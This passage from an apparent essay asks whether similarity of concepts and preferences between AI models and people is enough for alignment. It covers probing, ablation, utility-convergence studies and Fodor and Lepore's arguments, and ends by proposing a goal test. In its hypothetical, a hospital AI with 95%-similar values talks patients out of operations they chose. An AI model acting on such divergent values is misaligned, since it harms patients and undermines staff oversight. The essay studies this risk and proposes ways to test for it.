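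The pattern is also weaker than the averages suggest. On everyday situations the gap between hard and easy problems was only 0.007, so the effect comes mainly from science and common misconceptions. The scores are also raw, without the calibration that Gröger and colleagues recommend. Each group contains just over 200 problems, and if a layer has 2,000 units, their estimate implies that even unrelated random networks could score about 0.9. Real networks should score less than this by chance, because their units are correlated, but the difference between 0.897 and 0.830 is still hard to interpret. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which doesn't grow with width in this way, is also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The 70-billion-weight models also followed the pattern.

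Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 after training. Untrained models have random weights, so their similarity must come from their design and from receiving the same problems. This is a reason to doubt that a high score between two trained models reflects what they have learned about the world.

### Information that models share but may not use

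Usama and Chang also tested whether the information that models share affects their answers. They trained a probe to predict one model's successes from its activations, then applied it to another model. It was right about the second model 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probe does only about three points better. The paper doesn't explain how a probe built for one model's units can work on a model with a different number of units.

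Usama and Chang then used ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity to see what changes. For example, if a probe depends only on the third number in an activation vector, ablation would erase that number, leave the rest alone and let the model answer. They removed the directions that best predicted correct answers, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That figure came from five problems, the only ones that all 14 models had solved. When they included problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

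They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. I think the test is too indirect to show this. A signal that predicts success may just reflect how hard a problem looks, and there's no reason deleting that should change the answer. Deleting something the answer depends on, such as whether the patient consented, would be more informative. Usama and Chang did find that switching off a single attention head, one of the parts of a layer that move information between words, changed up to 63% of answers in one model. But they tested this on only 30 problems per model, and switching off a head also disrupts much else.

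All of this comes from one preprint about models with at most 72 billion weights, and Usama and Chang acknowledge that much larger models might differ.

### Joining layers and transferring directions

A more direct way to test whether two networks use their representations alike is to run one on the other's states, as Li and colleagues did when they stitched together layers of two predictors. According to Usama and Chang, Bansal and co-workers found in 2021 that stitching works for early and middle layers but fails for late ones. This fits the idea that models take in a problem similarly but answer it differently.

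Stitching can succeed even when the distances between states differ in the two networks. If we join the first layer of the original alarm network to the last layer of the stretched one, through a connection that multiplies the second unit by ten, the alarm works perfectly. But if we join the same first layer to the last layer of the reversed network, the hybrid does what the reversed network does and turns the alarm down. A successful stitch shows that one network's states contain the information the other needs, but not that both networks use it in the same way.

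Transferring a direction tests what a state causes. In a typical version, a researcher would proceed like this:

1. Record one model's activations for many sentences that describe harm, and for similar sentences that don't.
2. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction in that model's activation space.
3. Add this direction to the model's activations during some other task, and check that the model now behaves as if someone were in danger.
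4. Use both models' activations for the same sentences to work out a map from the first space to the second, and convert the direction with it.
5. Add the converted direction to the second model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes in the same way.

In the reversed alarm network, the direction for harm would lower the alarm instead of raising it, so this test would reveal the difference that stitching missed. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Huang and others as showing that linear maps can transfer behaviour from one language model to another. They also report that Todd and others' function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a particular task, transfer well in early layers and less well in late ones.

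We have to compare how people and machines use their concepts by looking at what they choose and do, because we can't connect a human brain to a language model or add a direction to the brain's activity.

### Preferences that grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option when it doesn't care comes out as undecided. They then gave every outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the model prefers it. The utility varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

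P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1.2, y has 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' lists of utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that are proportional and −1 for lists that are exact opposites. The lists became more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers call this utility convergence and suggest it comes from overlapping training data.

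This comparison avoids the problem of matching axes, because every model's list covers the same 500 outcomes. It also shows whether a system favors or opposes an outcome, which distances can't show. A machine that wants to cause harm and one that wants to prevent it could represent incidents with the same distances between them, but their utilities for those incidents would have opposite signs.

But similar utilities don't show that two systems have similar concepts. The nurse and the machine could agree on hundreds of pairs, and their disagreement about consent would appear only if the list included something like a year of successful operations on willing patients.

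### Whether the preferences guide what models do

Wanting something normally involves a tendency to bring it about. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Answering an open question goes beyond choosing between A and B, but the model is still only saying what it would choose.

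Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the choice procedure with seven newer models and found equally coherent preferences. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

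Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake. The models could write better, since entries written with a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries from the same prompt without it. Entries written for a harmful prize won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize, so what was at stake could make some difference.

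Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of desires that motivate a model in other settings. This seems right for these tasks, but a conscientious nurse might write equally good notes whatever charity the hospital promised to support. The test covers only one way of acting on a preference, and they cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

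### Preferences that depend on the setting

Other critics doubt that a model has one set of preferences to compare. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices when they were answering directly and when they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of broad categories stayed mostly the same across settings, but the rankings within them changed a good deal. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as worth one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

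Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the most sensitive to the setting. If the ward's machine is like these models, it could weigh harms differently when advising a surgeon than when writing a leaflet for patients. A close match with the nurse in one setting might not carry over to the other.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether models' choices follow a consistent principle. A model that prefers a hospital halving its infections to a town getting a new library should also prefer the hospital ending its infections to the town getting the library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. They then counted how often a model's preference for an outcome stayed the same or grew with every improvement.

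The GPT-5.4 models passed 25 to 54% of the time when they answered at once, and 58 to 74% when they reasoned first. The middle-sized model did best in both conditions, so coherence didn't simply increase with model size. Ajayi and colleagues chose the test partly because it is strict: one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. But their results and Trhlik's suggest that the convergence Mazeika and colleagues found may be more reliable for the broad order of outcomes than for exact trade-offs. The nurse and the machine differ over a trade-off, because only the machine counts a successful operation as a drawback.

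Models could also converge with each other without converging with people. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compared models with people indirectly. They compared models' political preferences with those of politicians simulated by another language model, and found that most models clustered together. They also simulated a citizens' assembly from census profiles and used it as a target for changing a model's preferences. They found that GPT-4o values future money less the longer the wait, along much the same kind of curve as people do. Other results look less human, such as GPT-4o's willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A better test for the ward would give the same pairs of outcomes to the machine and to many nurses, and check whether their choices predict what each of them does on a shift.

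## Whether a similar goal is similar enough

Suppose the hospital gives the same pairs of outcomes to the machine and to fifty nurses, and the machine's preferences match the nurses' with a score of 0.95. Most people would say that the machine has nearly the same goal as the nurses. Fodor and Lepore argued in the first part of their 1999 paper that nearly the same probably isn't good enough, although most people would say it is. They granted for the sake of argument that someone might find a way to measure similarity of content, and asked what use the measure would be. They suspected that defenders of similarity planned to replace "same content" with "similar content" in older theories without checking that the theories would still work.

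### Truth, composition and translation

Fodor and Lepore name four jobs for a theory of meaning:

- say what would make a thought true or satisfy a desire
- say how the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts
- say what a good translation preserves
- explain what people do by what they want and believe

They think similarity probably fails at all of them, including truth. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. They guess that a theory built on similarity would instead connect "is dead" with a range of properties that resemble being dead. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed resembles being dead, but a man in a coma is alive, so the theory gets the truth conditions wrong. Requiring only rough truth doesn't fix this, because dogs resemble cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

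A defender of similarity doesn't have to accept this picture. The nurse's and the machine's concepts of harm could each have exact conditions that differ slightly, and similarity would matter only when we compare the two. But then we need a measure of how alike two sets of satisfying states are. The obvious candidate is overlap, but Fodor and Lepore point out that it gives odd results. Male college seniors are more like female college seniors than like rocks, yet the group of male seniors shares no members with either. The hospital has more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which two goals overlap on almost every ordinary day but diverge over a year of surgery.

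Composition raises a different difficulty. Anything that is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any sentence that contains the word, but similarity doesn't carry over in this way. "Cat" is similar to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because both are felines. "Leopard" is similar to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because both are dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar to "cat".

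The example works by switching from one respect, being feline, to another, being dangerous. On a single measure, similarity can't vanish so abruptly, but it can still be lost in small steps. If we think of two lists of preferences as arrows, a cosine similarity of 0.95 means the angle between them is about 18 degrees. Five changes of that size in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, where the cosine is about zero. So the ward machine's developers could compare each new version with the one before, get 0.95 every time, and after five updates have a machine whose preferences are unrelated to the original's.

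Many people think that similarity of meaning is a suitable standard for translation, since translation also seems to lose a little at each step. Fodor and Lepore reply that a language has infinitely many sentences, so finite instructions for translating it have to match words with words ("chat" with "cat") and build sentences from them. If similarity is lost when words combine, it is lost in translation too. Their examples show that similarity can be lost this way, but not how often it is.

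They expect Churchland to answer that a new kind of theory needn't do the old jobs, and they object that this asks us to accept the theory without examining it first. For goals, at least, it is hard to give up the last of those jobs, predicting behavior, because the hospital wants to know the machine's goals mainly so that it can tell what the machine will do.

### Diamonds and zircons

We usually explain actions with a principle that philosophers call the practical syllogism. In Fodor and Lepore's version it runs roughly as follows:

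If someone wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes that they can bring Q about, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring Q about.

For example, the nurse wants the patient in bed four to stay unharmed (P). The nurse believes he won't stay unharmed unless someone withholds the next dose (Q), and so withholds it. P appears twice in the principle, once as what the person wants and once in what they believe, and Fodor and Lepore argue that it has to be the same P both times. They think even logically equivalent contents might not be close enough.

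Their main example is the zircon (they write "zerkon"), meaning a stone manufactured to be similar to a diamond. Suppose Marilyn Monroe wants a diamond, and believes that she won't get a zircon unless she goes to a certain market stall. If similar contents were enough for the principle, it would predict that she goes to the stall. She doesn't go, and that isn't irrational. People also pay more for one bottle of wine than they would for a rather similar one, and care which of two twins they marry. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger, and noticing the difference is a large part of what minds are for.

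Fodor and Lepore conclude from these cases that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and that it can matter which. A zircon looks like a diamond, which is enough for a stage prop but not for a buyer who cares what the stone is made of.

They add that a good explanation should also tell us what would have happened in other circumstances. Two contents that are merely similar might easily have been less similar, whereas identical contents couldn't have differed. Suppose a nurse and a machine both withhold a toxic dose, and "both want to prevent harm" seems to explain why. If the patient had agreed to take the drug as part of a trial, the nurse might have given it while the machine still counted it as a harm. The explanation that fits both of them now would then have failed for one of them.

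### Laws that don't need a shared goal

In the practical syllogism, though, both Ps belong to the same agent. Someone who thinks that different people's concepts are only similar can still say that the nurse's desire and belief involve exactly the same concept of harm, and that the machine's desire and belief likewise match each other. Block uses this to defend holism in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. Under the law, anyone who wants a goal and believes an action is necessary for it will try to do the action. Since the law covers every goal, it can be true of the nurse and the machine even if they have no goal in common. In *Structuring Thought*, Gifford (2016) makes the same point about Fodor's example of thirsty people seeking water. Gifford thinks we can explain their behavior by the rule that people tend to try to get what they want.

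Some useful generalizations are less abstract. Block considers the claim that a particular belief, that one is in immediate danger, causes a release of adrenalin. He suggests that this is no more a law of psychology than "large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars below" is a law of physics. Gifford takes such claims more seriously. He describes an experiment in which Diesendruck and Peretz told children about a scientist who invented either new artefacts or new kinds of animal. The children took account of the inventor's intentions when sorting the artefacts, but not when sorting the animals. To state this result, we have to say that the children shared something when they thought of an object as an artefact. Gifford argues that their concepts only need to have the same content, meaning that they refer to the same things, and can differ in other ways.

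Block accepts that holists will have few laws about particular beliefs, and he compares people with computers. A computer's complete state, down to every cell of its memory, hardly ever recurs, but we can still roughly explain what computers do. A rough explanation would be enough for the ward too. "Staff who want to prevent harm withhold fatal doses" could hold for both the nurses and the machine, with some exceptions.

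These replies protect the practical syllogism as long as each agent acts on its own beliefs, but they don't cover delegation. Suppose a nurse wants no patient to come to harm and asks the machine which of tomorrow's procedures will cause any. The machine lists a knee replacement that the patient chose and has waited a year for, and the busy nurse cancels everything on the list. The desire is the nurse's and the belief is the machine's, so the two Ps are only similar. Because people delegate to AI systems in order to act on answers they haven't worked out themselves, the zircon example raises a real problem here.

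### Getting by with similar concepts

The idea that similarity could replace identity is older than the networks Churchland wrote about. Block credits it to a 1973 book by Gilbert Harman and to his own 1986 paper, and compares it with degrees of belief. Suppose we are 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims. If we could only believe or disbelieve, we would have to believe each claim yet disbelieve that they are all true, since the chance of that is only 37%. The puzzle disappears once belief comes in degrees, and Harman and Block hoped that puzzles about sharing a meaning would too. But Block concedes that nobody had specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar, or how those dimensions relate to one another, which is close to Fodor and Lepore's complaint about respects.

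Block also reports the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that a state need only fit most of a role. If three inferences, A, B and C, define a concept, then any two of them are enough. By this test, the machine probably has the nurse's concept of harm, because a realistic list would have hundreds of inferences and the machine and the nurse differ only over those that involve consent. But the test gives every inference equal weight, so one about consent counts for no more than one about stubbed toes, even if the hospital performs 8,000 voluntary operations a year.

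For conversation, similarity looks more promising. Pollock, in *Mental content, holism and communication*, argues that people understand each other to the degree that their mental contents are similar, and that we can learn from what others tell us even when we grasp only something similar to what they meant. Some object that similarity has to presuppose identity. Pollock (2020), in *Holism, conceptual role, and conceptual similarity*, replies by basing similarity on the perceptual representations connected to each person's network of concepts. That makes similarity to us harder to achieve for a machine with no senses like ours. In the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, language models matched people worst on the senses and movement, so by Pollock's standard the machine's HARM may be further from the nurse's than its use of the word suggests. Misenheimer disagrees with Pollock and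 denies that mere similarity can replace a shared concept.

People can use words quite loosely in ordinary talk and still understand each other. Kjøll (2010), in *Word meaning, concepts and the representation of abstract entities*, describes a theory by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson on which a word often conveys a concept that is broader or narrower than the one it stands for. A nurse who says that a patient "has a temperature" means a high one, and colleagues work this out without noticing. Healey (1995), in *Communication as a Special Case of Misunderstanding*, starts from the intuition that speakers don't all mean the same thing by an expression.

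Gifford gives a more exact account of how much similarity a conversation needs. He calls two people's concepts counterparts in a conversation if they refer to the same thing and play the same part in every belief that matters to the conversation. In his example, "triceratops" and "torosaurus" name the same dinosaur. His nephew knows this, but Gifford doesn't, so he has two concepts where the boy has one. Gifford holds up a book called *The Mighty Triceratops* and asks whether his nephew has read it. If the boy says that he has read all his books about triceratops today, Gifford understands. If he says that he has read all and only his books about torosaurus, Gifford wrongly concludes that he hasn't read this one. The second answer misleads Gifford because he believes that the book is about triceratops, not torosaurus, and that belief matters to the conversation.

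Strictly, the nurse's and the machine's concepts of harm are counterparts only if they refer to the same things, and they may not. We could loosen the definition, though Gifford doesn't, to require only that the concepts agree on the cases under discussion. They would then be counterparts when the nurse and the machine discuss a fall, but not when they discuss a knee replacement.

This helps explain how people work together even though their concepts differ, as the studies of finches and politicians found. If two nurses disagree about bed straps, the disagreement makes no difference for most of a shift. When it does, they notice and argue about it, and neither can do much damage in the meantime. A machine might have far more options than a nurse, and might act on them before anyone notices a difference.

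### When 95% similar is 95% as good

Whether similarity is enough for action is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose the machine has to choose one of 100 possible plans for tomorrow. Each plan has a human score H, for how good people would think it, and a machine score A. We scale both so that the average plan scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the two scores are jointly normal (both follow the bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) with a correlation of 0.95, then

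H = 0.95A + 0.312Z

where Z is random, unrelated to A, and has the same average and standard deviation. The factor 0.312 is √(1 − 0.95²), which keeps the standard deviation of H at 1.

The machine picks the plan with the highest machine score, A. Since Z is unrelated to A, it averages 0 among the plans the machine picks, so the human score of the chosen plan is on average 0.95 times its machine score. With 100 independent plans, the highest of either score averages about 2.51, so the machine's pick has an average human score of 2.38, compared with 2.51 for the plan people would have picked. With 1,000 plans the figures are 3.08 and 3.24. However many plans there are, the average human score of the machine's pick is 95% of the average for the plan people would have picked, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be half.

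If all choices were like this, the hospital could decide how much it was willing to lose and set a threshold accordingly.

### When 95% similar is worth nothing

Now suppose that x is the number of serious falls prevented and y is the number of patients the machine talks out of operations they have chosen. People care only about x. The machine values x too, but also gives some weight to y, since it counts every incision as a harm:

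human value = x
machine value = 0.95x + 0.312y

We can write each set of values as an arrow, (1, 0) for people and (0.95, 0.312) for the machine. Both arrows have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. By that measure, the machine's values are as close to people's as in the previous example.

Suppose a morning of staff time is enough to prevent x falls and talk y patients out of surgery, as long as x + y/10 is at most 1. Spending the whole morning on falls gives the machine a value of 0.95. Spending it all on talking to patients gives 10 × 0.312 = 3.12, and every mixture is somewhere in between. So the machine chooses x = 0 and y = 10, and people get nothing. The nurse would probably count this as worse than nothing, because ten patients have lost operations they wanted.

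The machine's values are the same in every row of the next table, and only the options change. The best possible human value is always 1.

| Limit on the options | Machine's choice | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² at most 1 | x = 0.95, y = 0.312 | 0.95 |
| x + y at most 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | 1 |
| x + y/3 at most 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | 1 |
| x + y/4 at most 1 | x = 0, y = 4 | 0 |
| x + y/10 at most 1 | x = 0, y = 10 | 0 |

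In the first row, the options extend equally far in every direction, so people get a share exactly equal to the cosine. The jointly normal scores gave 95% for the same reason, because A and Z varied equally and independently. In the other rows, the machine does either perfectly or as badly as possible. It switches from the first to the second when a morning yields 0.95/0.312, or about 3.04, times as much y as x. Below that ratio, people lose nothing from the difference in values.

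A higher similarity moves this point but doesn't remove it. With a cosine of 0.99, the machine switches when y is about 7 times as easy to get as x, and with 0.999, when it is about 22 times as easy. But even with a cosine of 0.5, the machine would still choose x = 1 as long as y was at least twice as hard to get as x. A hospital that required a cosine of at least 0.99 could therefore accept a disastrous machine and reject a harmless one.

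What the difference is about also matters. Suppose another machine values only things that people value, but in different proportions. People care equally about preventing falls and preventing infections, and this machine counts each fall twice. The cosine between (1, 1) and (2, 1) is again 0.95. If the hospital can prevent either 10 falls or 19 infections, the machine chooses the falls, because it scores them 20 and the infections 19, although people would be better off with the infections prevented. But the plan it chooses is always at least half as good for people as any other, because its value for any plan is at least the human value and at most twice that. No such limit applies to the machine that cares about voluntary operations, although its cosine is the same.

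Fodor and Lepore were therefore right that similarity can't simply replace identity, and that everything depends on how two contents are similar. But we can identify the relevant respects and work out what we lose when contents differ in them. That requires knowing which options the machine has and where its values differ from ours, and no single threshold of similarity covers both.

Colleagues who disagree may often be more like the machine that counts falls twice. Most nurses care about the same things in different proportions, and none of them can get ten times as much of what they alone value. That may be why their differences do so little harm on a ward.

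### What a goal test would have to report

A similarity score depends on the options in the test. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount across the options, the human and machine values have a correlation of 0.95. If y varies ten times as much as x, as it could when ten conversations take as long as preventing one fall, the correlation is 0.29. Testing the machine on the choices it will actually have would have exposed the problem. A high cosine on a general list of outcomes, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues used, would be weak evidence of agreement about staff time on a ward.

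The test would also have to establish what the machine values that people don't, and whether people are indifferent to it or dislike it. Mahner and colleagues' method of removing one dimension at a time could help if researchers applied it to choices about harm. For each difference, the hospital would then want to know the exchange rate at which the machine's choice switches. That rate may vary between settings. If it varied as much as exchange rates typically did in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, it could drop from 3.04 to 1.23, so a machine that took account of falls when advising a surgeon might neglect them when writing a leaflet.

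The most direct measure is the loss, which is how much worse people judge the option the machine ranks highest to be than the best option people can find. To measure it, researchers would let the machine search through as many options as it will have on the ward. They should report the largest losses as well as the average, because in the table the machine does perfectly until it fails completely. Running the same test with one nurse choosing on behalf of the others would show how much of the loss comes from ordinary human disagreement. Because small changes add up, the developers should repeat the test against the nurses' judgements after each update instead of comparing the new version with the last one.

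The test might show that the ward's machine agrees with the nurses about falls, doses and infections but counts incisions as harms even when patients have agreed to them. It might also show that the machine would neglect falls once preventing one took as much staff time as persuading about three patients not to have surgery. The hospital could then let it check prescriptions but keep it away from the surgical waiting list.
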